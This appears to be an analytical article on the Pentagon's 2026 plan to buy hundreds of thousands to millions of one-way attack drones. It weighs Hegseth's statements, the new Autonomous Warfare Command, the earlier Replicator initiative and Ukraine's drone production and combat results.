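# The Pentagon's plan for millions of one-way attack drones

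## What Hegseth announced in October 2026

On 14 October 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US Defense Secretary, said that the American military would be "dealing with hundreds of thousands of one-way attack systems this year" and with millions in later years. He spoke in Washington at the annual meeting of the Association of the United States Army, a non-profit that supports the service. A one-way attack drone is an uncrewed aircraft that carries a warhead and is destroyed when it strikes. Russia, Ukraine and Iran have all used such drones heavily. The Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which since 2025 also calls itself the Department of War) adopted them late. Military officials say US forces are years behind their adversaries, according to Tuva Siegel, who writes for the defence site Warrior Maven. To catch up, the Pentagon has begun a series of purchases, and it plans a new headquarters, the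 Autonomous Warfare Command or AutoWarCom, to coordinate how the services buy and use autonomous weapons.

### The wording of the statement

Hegseth made the remark on a panel about Project Agincourt, the interim team preparing AutoWarCom. Oliverio's *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (2026) and *US plans millions of drones for future wars* (2026), from the Indian news agency IANS, quote the sentence in identical words. There is therefore little doubt about what he said, though it is less clear what he committed the Pentagon to.

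Hegseth was asking for money to build American drones, and "dealing with" them could mean ordering, testing, storing or issuing them to a platoon, steps that can be many months apart. IANS reported that the United States plans to "deploy" the drones this year, which is a stronger promise than the one in the quotation. Hegseth was firmer in a video message about an earlier purchase, reported in Fox News' *War Secretary Pete Hegseth highlights America's 'Drone Dominance' push*, where he said the military must be able to "field large quantities of capable attack drones". The Defense Department also promised faster "production and fielding" in *Pentagon to Increase Low-Cost Drone Production in U.S*. One verb in a panel discussion is weak evidence of intent, and it doesn't commit the Pentagon to a delivery figure.

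The meaning of "this year" matters more, because the two possible readings end nine months apart. Hegseth could have meant calendar year 2026, which had eleven weeks left, or the government's fiscal year 2027, which began on 1 October 2026 and runs to 30 September 2027.

Judging by earlier plans, Hegseth probably meant the fiscal year rather than the calendar year. In December 2025, according to Oliverio, the Army announced a $1 billion initiative to buy about 340,000 small drones over two years, with tens of thousands arriving in 2026 and hundreds of thousands by 2027. At a press conference in Singapore on 30 May 2026, Hegseth set a target of 300,000 drones by 2027, according to Siegel. His October figure matches the 2027 figures in both plans. If he meant the calendar year, the Pentagon was about a year ahead of its own schedule, and he would very likely have said so. He was also talking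 about budgets at the time, which Pentagon officials discuss in fiscal years.

That is an inference, and neither report confirms it or rules it out. Hegseth may simply have described a two-year purchase as if it would take one year. Still, the fairest deadline to hold him to is 30 September 2027, with the count at the end of 2026 as an early check. Even that deadline is demanding, because "hundreds of thousands" means at least 200,000, which is more than half of the two-year purchase.

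Hegseth gave no date for the "millions" of drones and did not say which kind he meant. They also depend on money that Congress has not approved.

### What kind of drone

The kind of drone matters because "one-way attack drone" covers weapons that have little in common except that they are destroyed in the attack. FPV (first-person-view) drones are at the small end of the range. A pilot watches the drone's camera feed through goggles or on a screen and steers it into a vehicle, a trench or a single soldier. The pilot has to stay in contact with the aircraft, usually by radio, so an FPV drone is a weapon for troops at or near the front. A long-range one-way attack drone works more like a slow, cheap cruise missile. The crew enters the target's coordinates before launch, and the aircraft flies there autonomously over hundreds of kilometres, carrying a much heavier warhead.

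LUCAS, the Low-cost Unmanned Combat Attack System, is the American example of the long-range type and follows the design of Iran's Shahed-136. Tucker's *How the Pentagon plans to spend $50 billion on drone warfare* describes a test at which officials, soldiers and reporters watched on screens as a LUCAS flew in low and fast and smashed through a cement structure, damage that no FPV drone could do to a building.

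The Pentagon sorts drones into groups, mainly by weight. Group 1 covers drones under 20 pounds (9 kilograms), Group 2 those up to 55 pounds (25 kilograms), and Group 3 those up to 1,320 pounds (about 600 kilograms). The small FPV drones the Pentagon is buying belong to Group 1, and LUCAS belongs to Group 3. Military planners call a drone of any size "attritable" if it is cheap enough that commanders can accept losing it.

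"AI-enabled" means that software does some of a human operator's work, such as recognising a vehicle in the camera image or holding course towards it after the radio link fails. Many FPV drones have little or no such software, so the word "autonomous" in the new command's name covers many weapons that a person steers all the way to the target.

A total that combines drones of different sizes is a poor measure of military power or cost. The Army's December 2025 figures of $1 billion for 340,000 drones work out to roughly $2,900 each. At that price, a million drones would cost about $2.9 billion, which is not a large sum for the Pentagon. Long-range drones cost many times more each. Hegseth's figure of hundreds of thousands is believable for small drones but much less so for drones like LUCAS.

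### Who is buying them

Hegseth announced AutoWarCom on 30 September 2026 in a speech at the Marine Corps base in Quantico, Virginia. The command does not yet exist, so it is not buying any of these drones. The Pentagon needs legislation to create it and aims to have it in place by 1 October 2027, as Vincent (2026) reported in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*. Such combatant commands are rare. The US military has eleven, and the most recent, Space Command, dates from 2019, according to Reuters' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026). *Reshaping Defense* (Cancian, 2026) reviewed the initiatives Hegseth had announced and concluded that all of them face a long process, even those with bipartisan support.

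If Hegseth meant fiscal 2027, then, the year in which he expects hundreds of thousands of drones will end on the day before the deadline for the command that is supposed to coordinate them. Until then the buying falls to other offices:

- The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, runs the Drone Dominance Program, a $1.1 billion effort to buy small one-way attack drones through repeated competitions.
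- The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), which the Pentagon set up in 2025, works on larger attack drones.
- The Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps buy drones for their own units.

The split between small and large drones comes from a senator who, at a Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) hearing on 3 March, described Drone Dominance as an effort on Group 1 FPV drones and DAWG as the lead on larger ones. That split has already changed on paper. Officials disclosed at the October meeting that a new Task Force Autonomous Warfare, inside Special Operations Command, had absorbed DAWG, according to the trade press summary in *Breaking Defense Reports on AUSA 2026, Autonomy Push and Army Modernization Challenges* (2026).

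The services are reorganising as well. On 1 October Adam Telle, the acting Army Secretary, ordered the creation of an Army command for autonomous systems and a single acquisition executive for autonomy, as *Army creates autonomy command amid Hegseth's robo-warfare push* (Demarest, 2026) first reported. The single executive is meant to put one office in charge of buying the Army's priority autonomous systems, according to *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare* (Scanlon, 2026). Every service is also to form a component command, its own contribution to the joint headquarters, as *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reported from the panel.

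Hegseth's total is thus a sum across several buyers, and no single office below the secretary is responsible for it. Inconsistent naming makes the total harder to follow. Oliverio and IANS both describe Drone Dominance as an Army programme, although DIU runs it for the whole Pentagon. Both also use "Drone Dominance initiative" for the fiscal 2027 budget's $53.6 billion drone request, which is about fifty times the size of the programme and also covers defences against drones, logistics and personnel.

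### From the executive order to the command

The plan took about seventeen months to reach its present form.

- June 2025: President Donald Trump signed an executive order, "Unleashing American Drone Dominance", on both commercial and military drones, as ClearanceJobs (2025), a site for workers with security clearances, recounts.
- 10 July 2025: Hegseth sent senior officials a memorandum on getting cheap drones built and into service faster and in huge numbers. The Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Pursues ‘High-Low’ Approach to Drone Procurement* treats it as the start of the cheap half of a two-part buying strategy.
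- December 2025: The Pentagon asked manufacturers for more than 300,000 drones, beginning with small attack drones, an appeal set out in the U.S. Army's *War Department asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply*.
- March 2026: Pentagon officials told Congress that they were committing $1.1 billion and meant to arm troops with 30,000 attack drones, according to *Pentagon Urges Drone Dominance as Modern Warfare Transforms*.
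- April 2026: The Pentagon presented its $53.6 billion request as the largest US investment ever in drones and counter-drone technology, according to Ars Technica's *Pentagon wants $54B for drones, more than most nations’ military budgets* (2026).
- 30 May 2026: Hegseth gave the target of 300,000 drones by 2027 in Singapore.
- 30 September 2026: Hegseth announced AutoWarCom and set up Project Agincourt.
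- 14 October 2026: Hegseth spoke of hundreds of thousands this year and millions later.
- 30 November 2026: The leaders of Project Agincourt issued a memorandum with near-term deadlines, among them the nomination of a commander by 7 January 2027, as Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported.

The quantities in this list are more consistent than they look. The figure of 30,000 from March 2026 is consistent with the "tens of thousands" that the Army expected in that year, and the figure of 300,000 from December and May is the rounded total for the two-year purchase. Only the figure of millions is new, and Hegseth added it in October, after the budget request had gone to Congress and before anyone had published a programme to buy that many drones.

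### The two claims behind the plan

Hegseth claims that American industry can build the drones in these numbers, and that cheap autonomous systems can replace expensive conventional weapons. Either claim could be true without the other. The Pentagon might receive a million small drones and still need as many missiles as before, or it might find that LUCAS drones can do the job of missiles but fail to get enough of them.

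To get the number of drones it wants, the Pentagon is relying on what it calls a stable demand signal. According to the U.S. Army, this means the government makes firm plans to buy many drones on a regular schedule over a long period, so that companies can count on the orders and spend their own capital on factories. The reasoning is sound as far as it goes, since a firm that expects one contract will not build a factory sized for ten. But on 14 October, Oliverio reports, Hegseth called the roughly $50 billion in new money a one-time investment and not a yearly allocation. That is hard to reconcile with a promise of regular orders, because a manufacturer deciding whether to build a large plant will want to know who pays for the drones after that money runs out.

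Producing drones in volume is also in tension with changing them quickly. Hegseth said at Quantico that the war in Ukraine shows that no single type of drone wins a war and that the advantage lies in a system built to adapt quickly, as Vincent reported. An army that takes this seriously will not want to stockpile a million drones of one design, because the enemy may learn to jam them before they are used. It needs factories that can produce in volume and change the product every few months, which is harder and probably more expensive. The number that matters is how many working drones units have, and it will lag behind orders and contract awards.

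The case for replacing costly weapons depends on the cost exchange, which compares what one side spends on an attack with what the other side loses or spends to stop it. Vincent found in the November memorandum that the leaders of Project Agincourt wrote "winning the cost exchange" into AutoWarCom's mission. Reuters describes the new command as part of a push to replace costly conventional platforms with cheaper, AI-driven systems, and reports a growing recognition inside the Pentagon that relying on some of the world's most expensive weapons is not sustainable.

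In a video reported by Fox News, Hegseth said the United States cannot afford to shoot down cheap drones with $2 million missiles. This is a good argument for cheaper defences, but it supports buying attack drones only if the opponent must also fire something expensive at each one or lose something valuable. Much of the advantage disappears if the opponent can stop them with jamming, guns or cheap interceptor drones. The cost comparison also leaves out whether the weapon can do the job, and a Group 1 drone will not sink a warship or break open a deep bunker.

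Hegseth named Project Agincourt after the 1415 battle in which English longbowmen beat a larger French army in armour. He drew a parallel between that battle and the contest between cheap drones and expensive legacy weapons. Vincent points out that Hegseth did not mention that France won the Hundred Years' War, around 1453.

The Pentagon sometimes presents drones as an addition to the existing force rather than a replacement for part of it. The Arms Control Association describes a "high-low" strategy, in which the Pentagon buys vast numbers of disposable drones and a smaller number of capable, more expensive uncrewed aircraft. On the October panel, Hegseth said that the traditional defence companies remain important and that the military also needs lower-cost systems, according to Oliverio. This position is much easier to defend than the claim that drones will replace expensive weapons. A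 strike in which drones fly alongside cruise missiles and crewed jets is enough to support it. To support the replacement claim, a drone would have to do a job that the military previously gave to an expensive weapon, and do it for less, including the cost of drones lost on the way.

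## Replicator, the earlier attempt to field drones by the thousand

The closest precedent for Hegseth's plan is Replicator, which Kathleen Hicks, then the Deputy Secretary of Defense, announced on 28 August 2023. She promised "multiple thousands" of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months, or by August 2025 at the latest. According to the best public account, the Pentagon had delivered hundreds by then. If "multiple thousands" meant about 3,000, Hegseth's target of 300,000 drones is a hundred times larger.

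### The goal and the money

Hicks wanted to offset China's advantage in numbers, which she described as "more ships, more missiles, more forces". According to the Congressional Research Service briefing *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026), the reasoning was that spreading the military's firepower over many inexpensive systems makes it harder for the enemy to find and destroy, and turns the cost exchange in America's favour. The Pentagon now hopes AutoWarCom will do the same to the cost exchange. But Hicks's officials stressed that Replicator would supplement expensive weapons, not replace them, so they claimed less than Hegseth does.

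Replicator's planners had in mind a war over Taiwan. US intelligence assessed that China might act in 2027, according to the trade site DroneXL (2025). Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands US forces in the Indo-Pacific, has spoken of using drones to turn the Taiwan Strait into a "hellscape" in which Chinese forces could barely operate.

Hicks and her former speechwriter, Sherman, write in *Move Fast and Scale*, their insiders' history published in June 2026, that drones were only part of Replicator's purpose. Promising military technology often gets stuck between the prototype and production in quantity, a gap defence officials call the "valley of death". Hicks meant to get one technology across this gap quickly and then repeat the method on other problems, hence the name Replicator. The second round, Replicator 2, dealt with defences against small drones. Hicks told few people about the original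 plan in advance, so that nobody in the Pentagon could weaken it, and she announced it before anyone had chosen the systems.

Hicks's team expected to spend about $1 billion over two years, split roughly equally. The Congressional Research Service lists a $300 million request to move money from other accounts, $200 million in the 2024 appropriations and a $500 million request for 2025. The first two overlap because Senate appropriators took money from the sources named in the transfer request and put it in the 2024 act instead. Hicks and Sherman say the $200 million figure was deliberately lower than the true amount, to hide which budget lines held the drones.

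The best-known purchase was AeroVironment's Switchblade 600, a loitering munition, which is a drone that circles until its operator picks a target and then dives on it. The Pentagon also confirmed that the program included Anduril's Altius-600 and Ghost-X drones, Performance Drone Works' C-100, and uncrewed boats, and it hired seven companies to write software. It kept most of the list of systems secret. Several of these systems carry sensors but no warhead, so only some of the thousands of systems promised were one-way attack drones.

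Responsible Statecraft's *DoD promised a 'swarm' of attack drones. We're still waiting* estimates that a Switchblade 600 costs well over $100,000. At $100,000 each, Replicator's whole $1 billion would have bought 10,000, with nothing left for boats or software, so thousands was about as many as the money could buy. The Army's small drones are far cheaper and a different class of weapon, so Replicator's shortfall is a better guide to how the Pentagon will do with large drones than with small ones.

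### How many systems arrived

The Congressional Research Service reported that the Pentagon had fielded only hundreds of systems by summer 2025. It relied on remarks by one former official, T.S. Allen, who had directed the first phase of Replicator at DIU. He spoke at a panel on 21 August 2025, transcribed in the Brookings Institution's *Replicator and Beyond* (2025). Allen said his team had delivered "hundreds of drones to war fighters" by the time he left, a couple of months earlier, and had put thousands more on contract. The most widely quoted figure therefore describes early summer, not the deadline, though the total is unlikely to have grown from hundreds to several thousand in the few weeks between.

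Several current and former officials also put the number in the hundreds, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD touts ‘successful transition’ for Replicator initiative* (2025), while the Pentagon declined to give numbers or costs. The Washington Times (2025) interviewed a dozen people involved and reached the same estimate. Some executives with Replicator contracts told the newspaper that nobody had given them the target figure.

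The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Replicator 1.1 Initiative's Selected All-Domain, Attritable Autonomous Systems' Ability* (2025) examined whether the first batch of systems could meet the needs of the Indo-Pacific command, but the whole text is classified and the office has released no redacted version.

The people in charge give a different account. Hegseth told Congress in June 2025 that Replicator had made "enormous strides toward delivering and fielding multiple thousands" of systems, but he did not say they had arrived. Allen counted the contracts and called the result "sort of mission accomplished". Hicks and Sherman write that the initiative was on track when they left office in January 2025, that they cannot say whether industry met the deadline, and that it may have reached the goal since. That is possible, given the thousands on order, but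 the Pentagon would still have missed the deadline, which was the point of the target.

Allen's two numbers also matter for judging Hegseth's promise. A few weeks before Replicator's deadline, the Pentagon had ordered thousands more systems than troops had received, so an official could call the programme a success or a failure depending on which number he used.

### Why it fell short

Some of the hardware was not ready to build. Aditi Kumar, DIU's former second-in-command, told the Brookings audience that her team had deliberately bought two kinds of system. Some, like the Switchblade, were already in production, though she recalled that the factory was still making them in single digits. Others were risky new designs from new firms and might not succeed within two years.

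The Wall Street Journal, as summarised by Responsible Statecraft, reported that some systems were unfinished or existed only as concepts when the Pentagon selected them, and that others were unreliable, or too expensive or slow to mass-produce. Asia Times adds details from the same investigation, including a rudder failure on an uncrewed boat and weaknesses in the Switchblade's communications. Kumar's defence is reasonable as industrial policy, since new firms cannot grow without orders, but it is hard to reconcile with a public promise of thousands of drones by a fixed date.

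Lowering the cost was harder than it looks. Responsible Statecraft compares the Switchblade's price with that of Ukrainian attack drones that cost as little as $300, but those fly much shorter distances and carry much smaller warheads. Sam Tangredi, a critic cited by Asia Times, argued in 2024 that small drones lack the range, payload and lethality for a Pacific war. Hicks therefore needed drones that were cheap enough to lose but could cross long stretches of sea, and American industry had few of those to sell in 2023.

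The Pentagon also struggled to find software that would let a commander attack with drones from several manufacturers at once, dividing tasks among them and keeping them working together. In the summer of 2025 two drone boats collided in a test off California after a software fault, and DIU paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which was also supplying software for Replicator. Poor software does not directly reduce the number of drones delivered, but Kumar said DIU spent much of its resources on this problem because thousands of drones are of little use if a commander cannot direct them. If so, the low count was partly the result of DIU's decision to put resources into software, which was probably sensible.

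Replicator's money came late. The programme had no budget line of its own, and Hicks's team had planned on Congress passing budgets more or less on time. Congress passed the 2024 defence budget six months late. For 2025 it passed no regular defence appropriation and left the Pentagon on a continuing resolution, which largely freezes spending at the previous year's amounts and purposes. Senator Roger Wicker, who chairs the Senate Armed Services Committee, wrote in April 2025 that Replicator had spent $500 million. That was half the planned total, four months before the deadline. In July 2025, with a month left, the reconciliation act provided another $500 million, apparently to match the second year's request.

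Kumar said the team did not think it needed a bigger overall budget, only permission to use money that other programmes were not spending. She may be right about the total, but factories cannot use that money to hire workers until it has been transferred. William Greenwalt, an acquisition specialist, had warned the House Armed Services Committee in October 2023 that the Pentagon could meet such a timetable only in very limited circumstances and outside the normal budgeting rules. Secrecy made it harder to ask Congress for exceptions, since some members complained that they could not find out what Replicator was buying.

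Last, no single office was responsible for Replicator. DIU coordinated, the services did the buying, and a steering group under Hicks and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff met every quarter to clear obstacles. Hicks chose this arrangement because she thought an earlier central task force had left little lasting change in the services. Robert Gates had used that task force as defence secretary to get surveillance aircraft to Iraq and Afghanistan. Senate appropriators also wanted the services in charge.

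Replicator depended on the attention of one deputy secretary, Hicks, who read weekly progress reports until she left in January 2025. That made it fragile, whoever succeeded her. One former official told The Washington Times that the new administration treated it as "an extremely low priority". Another said DIU had to buy drones itself to make up for falling purchases by the services. But former officials have a motive to blame their successors, and Hegseth was publicly praising the programme in June 2025.

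Of these causes, the late money and the unready hardware best explain why Replicator fell short of the thousands of drones it planned to field. The software problem and the lack of an owner had more to do with whether the drones would have been useful and what happened to them afterwards.

### The case for Replicator

Supporters say the count is the wrong measure of Replicator. The strongest evidence for their claim about speed is the first round of selections. Hicks and Sherman say the Pentagon normally takes one to two years to match commanders' needs to available systems. Replicator's staff did it between late September and December 2023. They got the different offices to agree together on a secure call, whereas each office would usually wait for the previous one's memo.

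Allen gave the example of an Army brigade commander who visited the Replicator office around May 2025. A year earlier his brigade had no modern drones. Replicator had since supplied Switchblades, Ghost-Xs and C-100s, and in exercises he found them among his most lethal weapons. His staff then spent about an hour listing what still needed fixing. Allen also credited Replicator with helping the Navy build a fleet of uncrewed boats, but conceded that land forces probably need about ten times what it delivered.

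In November 2025 Daniel Driscoll, then the Army Secretary, told Reuters in an interview carried by The Jerusalem Post that the Army wanted at least a million drones within two to three years and perhaps millions annually after that. This was almost a year before Hegseth's October speech, and the Army was then buying about 50,000 a year. Hicks and Sherman are confident that Replicator laid the foundation for any success in reaching such goals. They also estimate that the July 2025 act put $4 billion to $8 billion into expanding the kinds of system that Replicator had bought. The estimate rests on their knowledge of which budget lines were involved, so outsiders cannot check it.

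The Pentagon rejects the idea that Replicator was a model. In a statement to The Washington Times (2025), it called the programme one of many workarounds to the existing buying system, which Hegseth's reforms are supposed to make unnecessary. His officials have their own reasons to deny the Biden administration's influence. But the war in Ukraine would have pushed any administration towards drones, and it is hard to separate Replicator's influence from the war's. DIU was also poorly placed to prove its case. *Defense Innovation Unit* (2025), a report by the congressional watchdog GAO, concluded that the unit needed to do more to assess its own progress.

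### From Replicator to DAWG

The Pentagon moved Replicator out of DIU in the second half of 2025. In November it confirmed that the entire portfolio had gone to DAWG, a new group within Special Operations Command under Lieutenant General Francis Donovan. DAWG had about two years to deliver. Some insiders told The Washington Times that the programme had always been meant to leave DIU. Others feared that a special operations headquarters would serve the rest of the military less well.

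Breaking Defense's *‘It’s alive’* (2025) reported that in December 2025 Paparo declared Replicator "alive" under its new name, meaning that his forces were using the drones in simulations and live exercises. At the same event Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, confirmed that DAWG handles large drones and Drone Dominance handles small ones. That division suits the Pacific, where distances are long. It also removed a confusion in Replicator, which had counted scout drones for an infantry brigade and boats for the open ocean toward the same target.

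Hegseth's officials have since tried to fix most of Replicator's faults. On hardware and software, the main step is a memorandum that Hegseth signed on 29 June 2026, the Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026). In it he concedes that the United States "has been slow to field these capabilities at scale" and gives a single manager, who reports to the deputy secretary, the power to decide when a drone is ready for mass production, to stop the fielding of any system, and to impose common technical standards so that different makes can work together. Major General Steven Marks, who succeeded Donovan at DAWG, told the Senate in written testimony that operators and engineers now work side by side to find faults before the Pentagon buys in bulk (Marks, *Statement by Major General Steven M. Marks*, 2026).

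Defense One's *The Pentagon's $54 billion bet on autonomous warfare* contrasts Replicator's borrowed funds with the 2027 request for DAWG, which is more than fifty times Replicator's two-year total. If Congress approves it, the request would end the funding shortage but not the dependence on irregular budgets.

Secrecy has hardly changed. The new manager must send the deputy secretary monthly progress reports and gains the power to classify information about the drones. Marks's testimony did not include the number of systems delivered.

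Of Replicator's faults, Hegseth has tried hardest to correct the lack of an owner, but the result is still unsettled. The buying offices remain separate, though on paper the portfolio manager now has authority over most of their drone programmes, and AutoWarCom is supposed to be the permanent military organisation for autonomous weapons. Meanwhile, the work keeps moving between organisations. Hegseth put DAWG under the portfolio manager in June 2026, and by October Task Force Autonomous Warfare had absorbed it.

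## Ukraine's drone production, the model the Pentagon cites

Replicator's managers struggled to find drones that American factories could build cheaply and in volume. Ukraine has a far smaller economy but makes millions of drones a year. A recent estimate puts its output of FPV drones at 8 to 9 million in 2026. At that rate, Ukraine would take about two weeks to make the 300,000 drones that Hegseth wants by 2027. Its output shows that such numbers are possible, at least for small drones in a country at war. It is less clear how much each drone achieves and how much of the Ukrainian system would work in the United States.

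### Output and prices

In 2022, seven Ukrainian companies were making about 5,000 drones a year, according to Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army that draws on interviews with 38 soldiers, manufacturers and officials. By 2025, more than 500 companies were making 4.5 million FPV drones a year. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026* gives the totals for the years between and the government's plan for 2026.

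Ukraine has since exceeded that plan, if its leaders are right. President Volodymyr Zelensky said in July 2026 that the country was making 10 million drones a year and could reach 20 million with foreign support (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*). Six weeks earlier, a deputy defence minister had told NATO lawmakers that four million a year was nowhere near enough, but he was probably citing the previous year's total (Korshak, 2026, *Ukrainian Military Calls on NATO Allies to Help*).

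The newest figure, from late November, is in RBC-Ukraine's *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів*, which reports that Ukraine made 8 to 9 million FPV drones that year. Yehor Firsov, a soldier and former member of parliament, made the estimate, which excludes bombers, fixed-wing drones and interceptors. It is roughly consistent with Zelensky's total, but neither number is an audited count, and Ukrainian officials tend to quote such numbers while asking allies for money.

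Russia's output is on a similar scale. Ukrainian intelligence believes that Russia plans 7.3 million FPV drones and 7.8 million drone warheads for 2026 (Romanenko, *Russia deploying additional forces to counter Ukrainian UAVs*, 2026). Ukraine's General Staff said this was three million more FPV drones than in 2025 (RBC-Ukraine, *Russia plans millions of FPV drones this year*, 2026). A Russian deputy defence minister said in July that drone deliveries to the army had more than doubled since 2025 (the state outlet Sputnik, *Supply of Drones to Russian Army More Than Doubled Compared to 2025*, 2026). Both sides report an increase, but the 7.3 million figure is Ukraine's estimate of Russia's plan.

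| Year | Ukraine | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 800,000 drones | |
| 2024 | 2.2 million drones | |
| 2025 | at least 4 million drones (Euromaidan Press); 4.5 million FPVs (Molloy) | about 4 million FPVs, by Ukrainian estimates |
| 2026 | 8–9 million FPVs (Firsov); 10 million drones of all types (Zelensky) | 7.3 million FPVs planned, by Ukrainian estimates |

Almost all of these drones are small. Ukraine makes about 300 long-range drones a day and wants to make 1,000, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia* (2026). The current rate is roughly 110,000 a year, or about 1% of Zelensky's total. Litnarovych's *Russia Could Soon Produce 500 Shahed and Jet Drones Daily* cites a Ukrainian intelligence estimate that Russia plans to make 110,000 long-range drones in 2026, about 60,000 of them for strikes. No country in this war makes large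 attack drones by the million, so if Ukraine is the guide, Hegseth's "millions" can only mean small ones.

Ukraine's small drones are cheap. Jakub Jajcay, a former Slovak officer who served for six months on a Ukrainian FPV team in 2024 and 2025, puts the cost of one sortie at about $500 in materiel. *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (Jajcay, 2025) adds that a model with ten kilometres of fibre-optic cable costs twice as much. Euromaidan Press reports that Ukraine's drone companies took in up to $2.3 billion in 2024. That averages about $1,000 per drone across all sizes. The US Army expects to pay nearly three times that for each small drone.

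The manufacturer SkyFall makes 123,000 drones a month, or one every 23 seconds, an executive at its British partner Skycutter said in Axios' *U.K.-Ukraine duo beats Americans at their own drone game* in April 2026. The two figures agree only roughly, since one drone every 23 seconds is about 114,000 a month even with nonstop production. Both come from a business partner with a commercial interest. If they are close to correct, SkyFall alone could fill the US Army's two-year order for 340,000 drones in about three months.

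Ukraine seems to fly far fewer drones than it makes. Molloy puts average use in 2025 at more than 200,000 a month, about half of production. Ukraine's uncrewed systems carried out nearly 357,000 combat missions in April 2026, according to figures from General Oleksandr Syrskyi, the commander-in-chief, reported by Romanenko. That count includes drones that fly many times. Zelensky's figure of 10 million a year would be more than 800,000 a month. Some of the difference must be drones that are used in training, stored or scrapped, and official figures may also be too optimistic. The front is still short of drones. Euromaidan Press cites an estimate from late 2025 that a brigade uses several hundred FPVs a month and needs about 2,500.

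At Ukraine's 2025 rate of use, the US Army's 340,000 drones would last about seven weeks.

### How Ukraine buys and changes its drones

Ukraine's drone industry grew without central planning, as hundreds of small firms and volunteer groups assembled drones from commercial parts. Jajcay found that a single unit often got its drones from many of these makers, each of which built them in its own way. Euromaidan Press reports that the sector lost about $46 million in 2022 and made a profit of more than $300 million in 2024.

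Units do some of the buying themselves. Under a government scheme called ePoints, a unit earns points for hits it can prove on video and spends them on equipment it chooses. A maker whose drones fail at the front loses customers, and the defence ministry gets a running record of which types work. Molloy reports that, according to that record, the most effective strike system of 2025 was the Vampire, a heavy bomber drone that drops its load and flies home, so it would not count towards the Pentagon's plan, which covers only one-way drones.

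Soldiers also talk directly to the people who design the drones, and one of Molloy's interviewees said the designs change weekly. In 2023 most FPVs used two radio bands, around 868 and 915 megahertz. After both sides built jammers for those bands, the makers spread their drones across frequencies from about 300 to 1,200 megahertz, and the jammers could no longer cover the whole range. Long-range drones change more slowly, and a major modification takes four to six weeks.

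The best-documented case is the fibre-optic drone, which trails a hair-thin cable back to its pilot and so has no radio link to jam. A Ukrainian radio expert identified Russian ones on 7 March 2024, and Ukrainians had copied them a week later, according to Molloy. Supply took much longer, because a new part needs a factory to make it. A Ukrainian manufacturer told her that his company built a fibre-optic drone in 2022, when 500 metres of cable cost $1,000, and that fibre production grew only in 2024 and 2025. By late 2025, fibre-guided drones made up 30 to 50% of the FPVs in some Russian units but only about 15% of Ukraine's, Euromaidan Press reports.

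Units have to train on, repair and find batteries for many incompatible models, which Ukrainians call a "zoo of drones". Molloy finds that the industry has begun to standardise.

### What the drones achieve

Most estimates put drones' share of casualties between half and four-fifths. Senator Jack Reed says more than half in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive Testimony on the American Small Drone Industrial Base* (2026), the transcript of a March hearing. Axios gives roughly 75%, and Molloy about 80%. Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, gives over 95% in Thomas's *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (2026), but he was counting strikes rather than casualties.

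Nobody can measure this well during a war. Ukraine's command counts "verified" targets, and verification depends heavily on video, which favours drones because, unlike shells, they film their own attacks. It is also hard to assign credit when several weapons hit the same target, or when a drone finds a target and artillery destroys it. Molloy's own study attributes about 80% of casualties to drones in one place and the majority to artillery in another. The Australian Army Research Centre, which published her work, has warned that soldiers readily generalise from success with one system.

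Jajcay thinks a figure of 60 to 70% is broadly accurate but notes that it covers every kind of drone. The share for one-way FPVs alone, the type the Pentagon is buying, is unknown.

For hit rates the evidence is narrower and better. Jajcay kept statistics on his team's sorties in the Donbas, with these results:

- 43% hit the intended target and detonated.
- Enemy jamming brought down 31%.
- About 10% reached the target, but the warhead failed.
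- Ukrainian jamming, switched on without warning, brought down about 3%.
- Interference from other drones accounted for at least 3%.

If these categories do not overlap, dead batteries, crashes and misses account for the remaining 10% or so. The success rate falls to between 20 and 30% when Jajcay includes missions his team had to refuse because of weather, faults or jamming. About a quarter of the drones could not take off. The team repaired some of these or stripped them for parts, but it needed roughly three drones for each hit. At that rate, 300,000 drones would produce about 100,000 hits.

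Many of those hits would add little. Most of Jajcay's sorties were against targets that a mortar or a reusable drone had already struck. Less than a tenth of his team's missions were precise strikes on targets that only an FPV could reach. A mortar shell costs under $100 and a good crew can land one in less than five minutes, while an FPV strike took about fifteen. He would advise NATO armies to buy mortars and a smaller number of better loitering munitions such as the Switchblade.

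His record covers only one team, and the equipment has improved since. Syrskyi's figures for April 2026 cover every uncrewed system Ukraine uses, including reusable bombers that can hit several targets in a flight. Their rate looks similar, at 160,700 verified targets from 357,000 missions, or 45%, but it is weak evidence about FPVs because of that mix.

FPVs also limit how Russian troops can attack, an effect that hit rates don't measure. Firsov says that Russian assault groups had 30 to 50 soldiers early in the war and now have two to four, because commanders can see almost anything that moves and send an FPV after it. Watling (2025), in *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine*, a study for the British think tank RUSI, describes a belt about 30 kilometres deep in which Ukrainian drones systematically hunt Russian forces. An army that must cross such a belt on foot is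 at a serious disadvantage even before a drone hits anyone. This seems a better argument for FPVs than the share of casualties they cause, and Jajcay's mortars could not produce the same effect alone.

### Why so many drones fail

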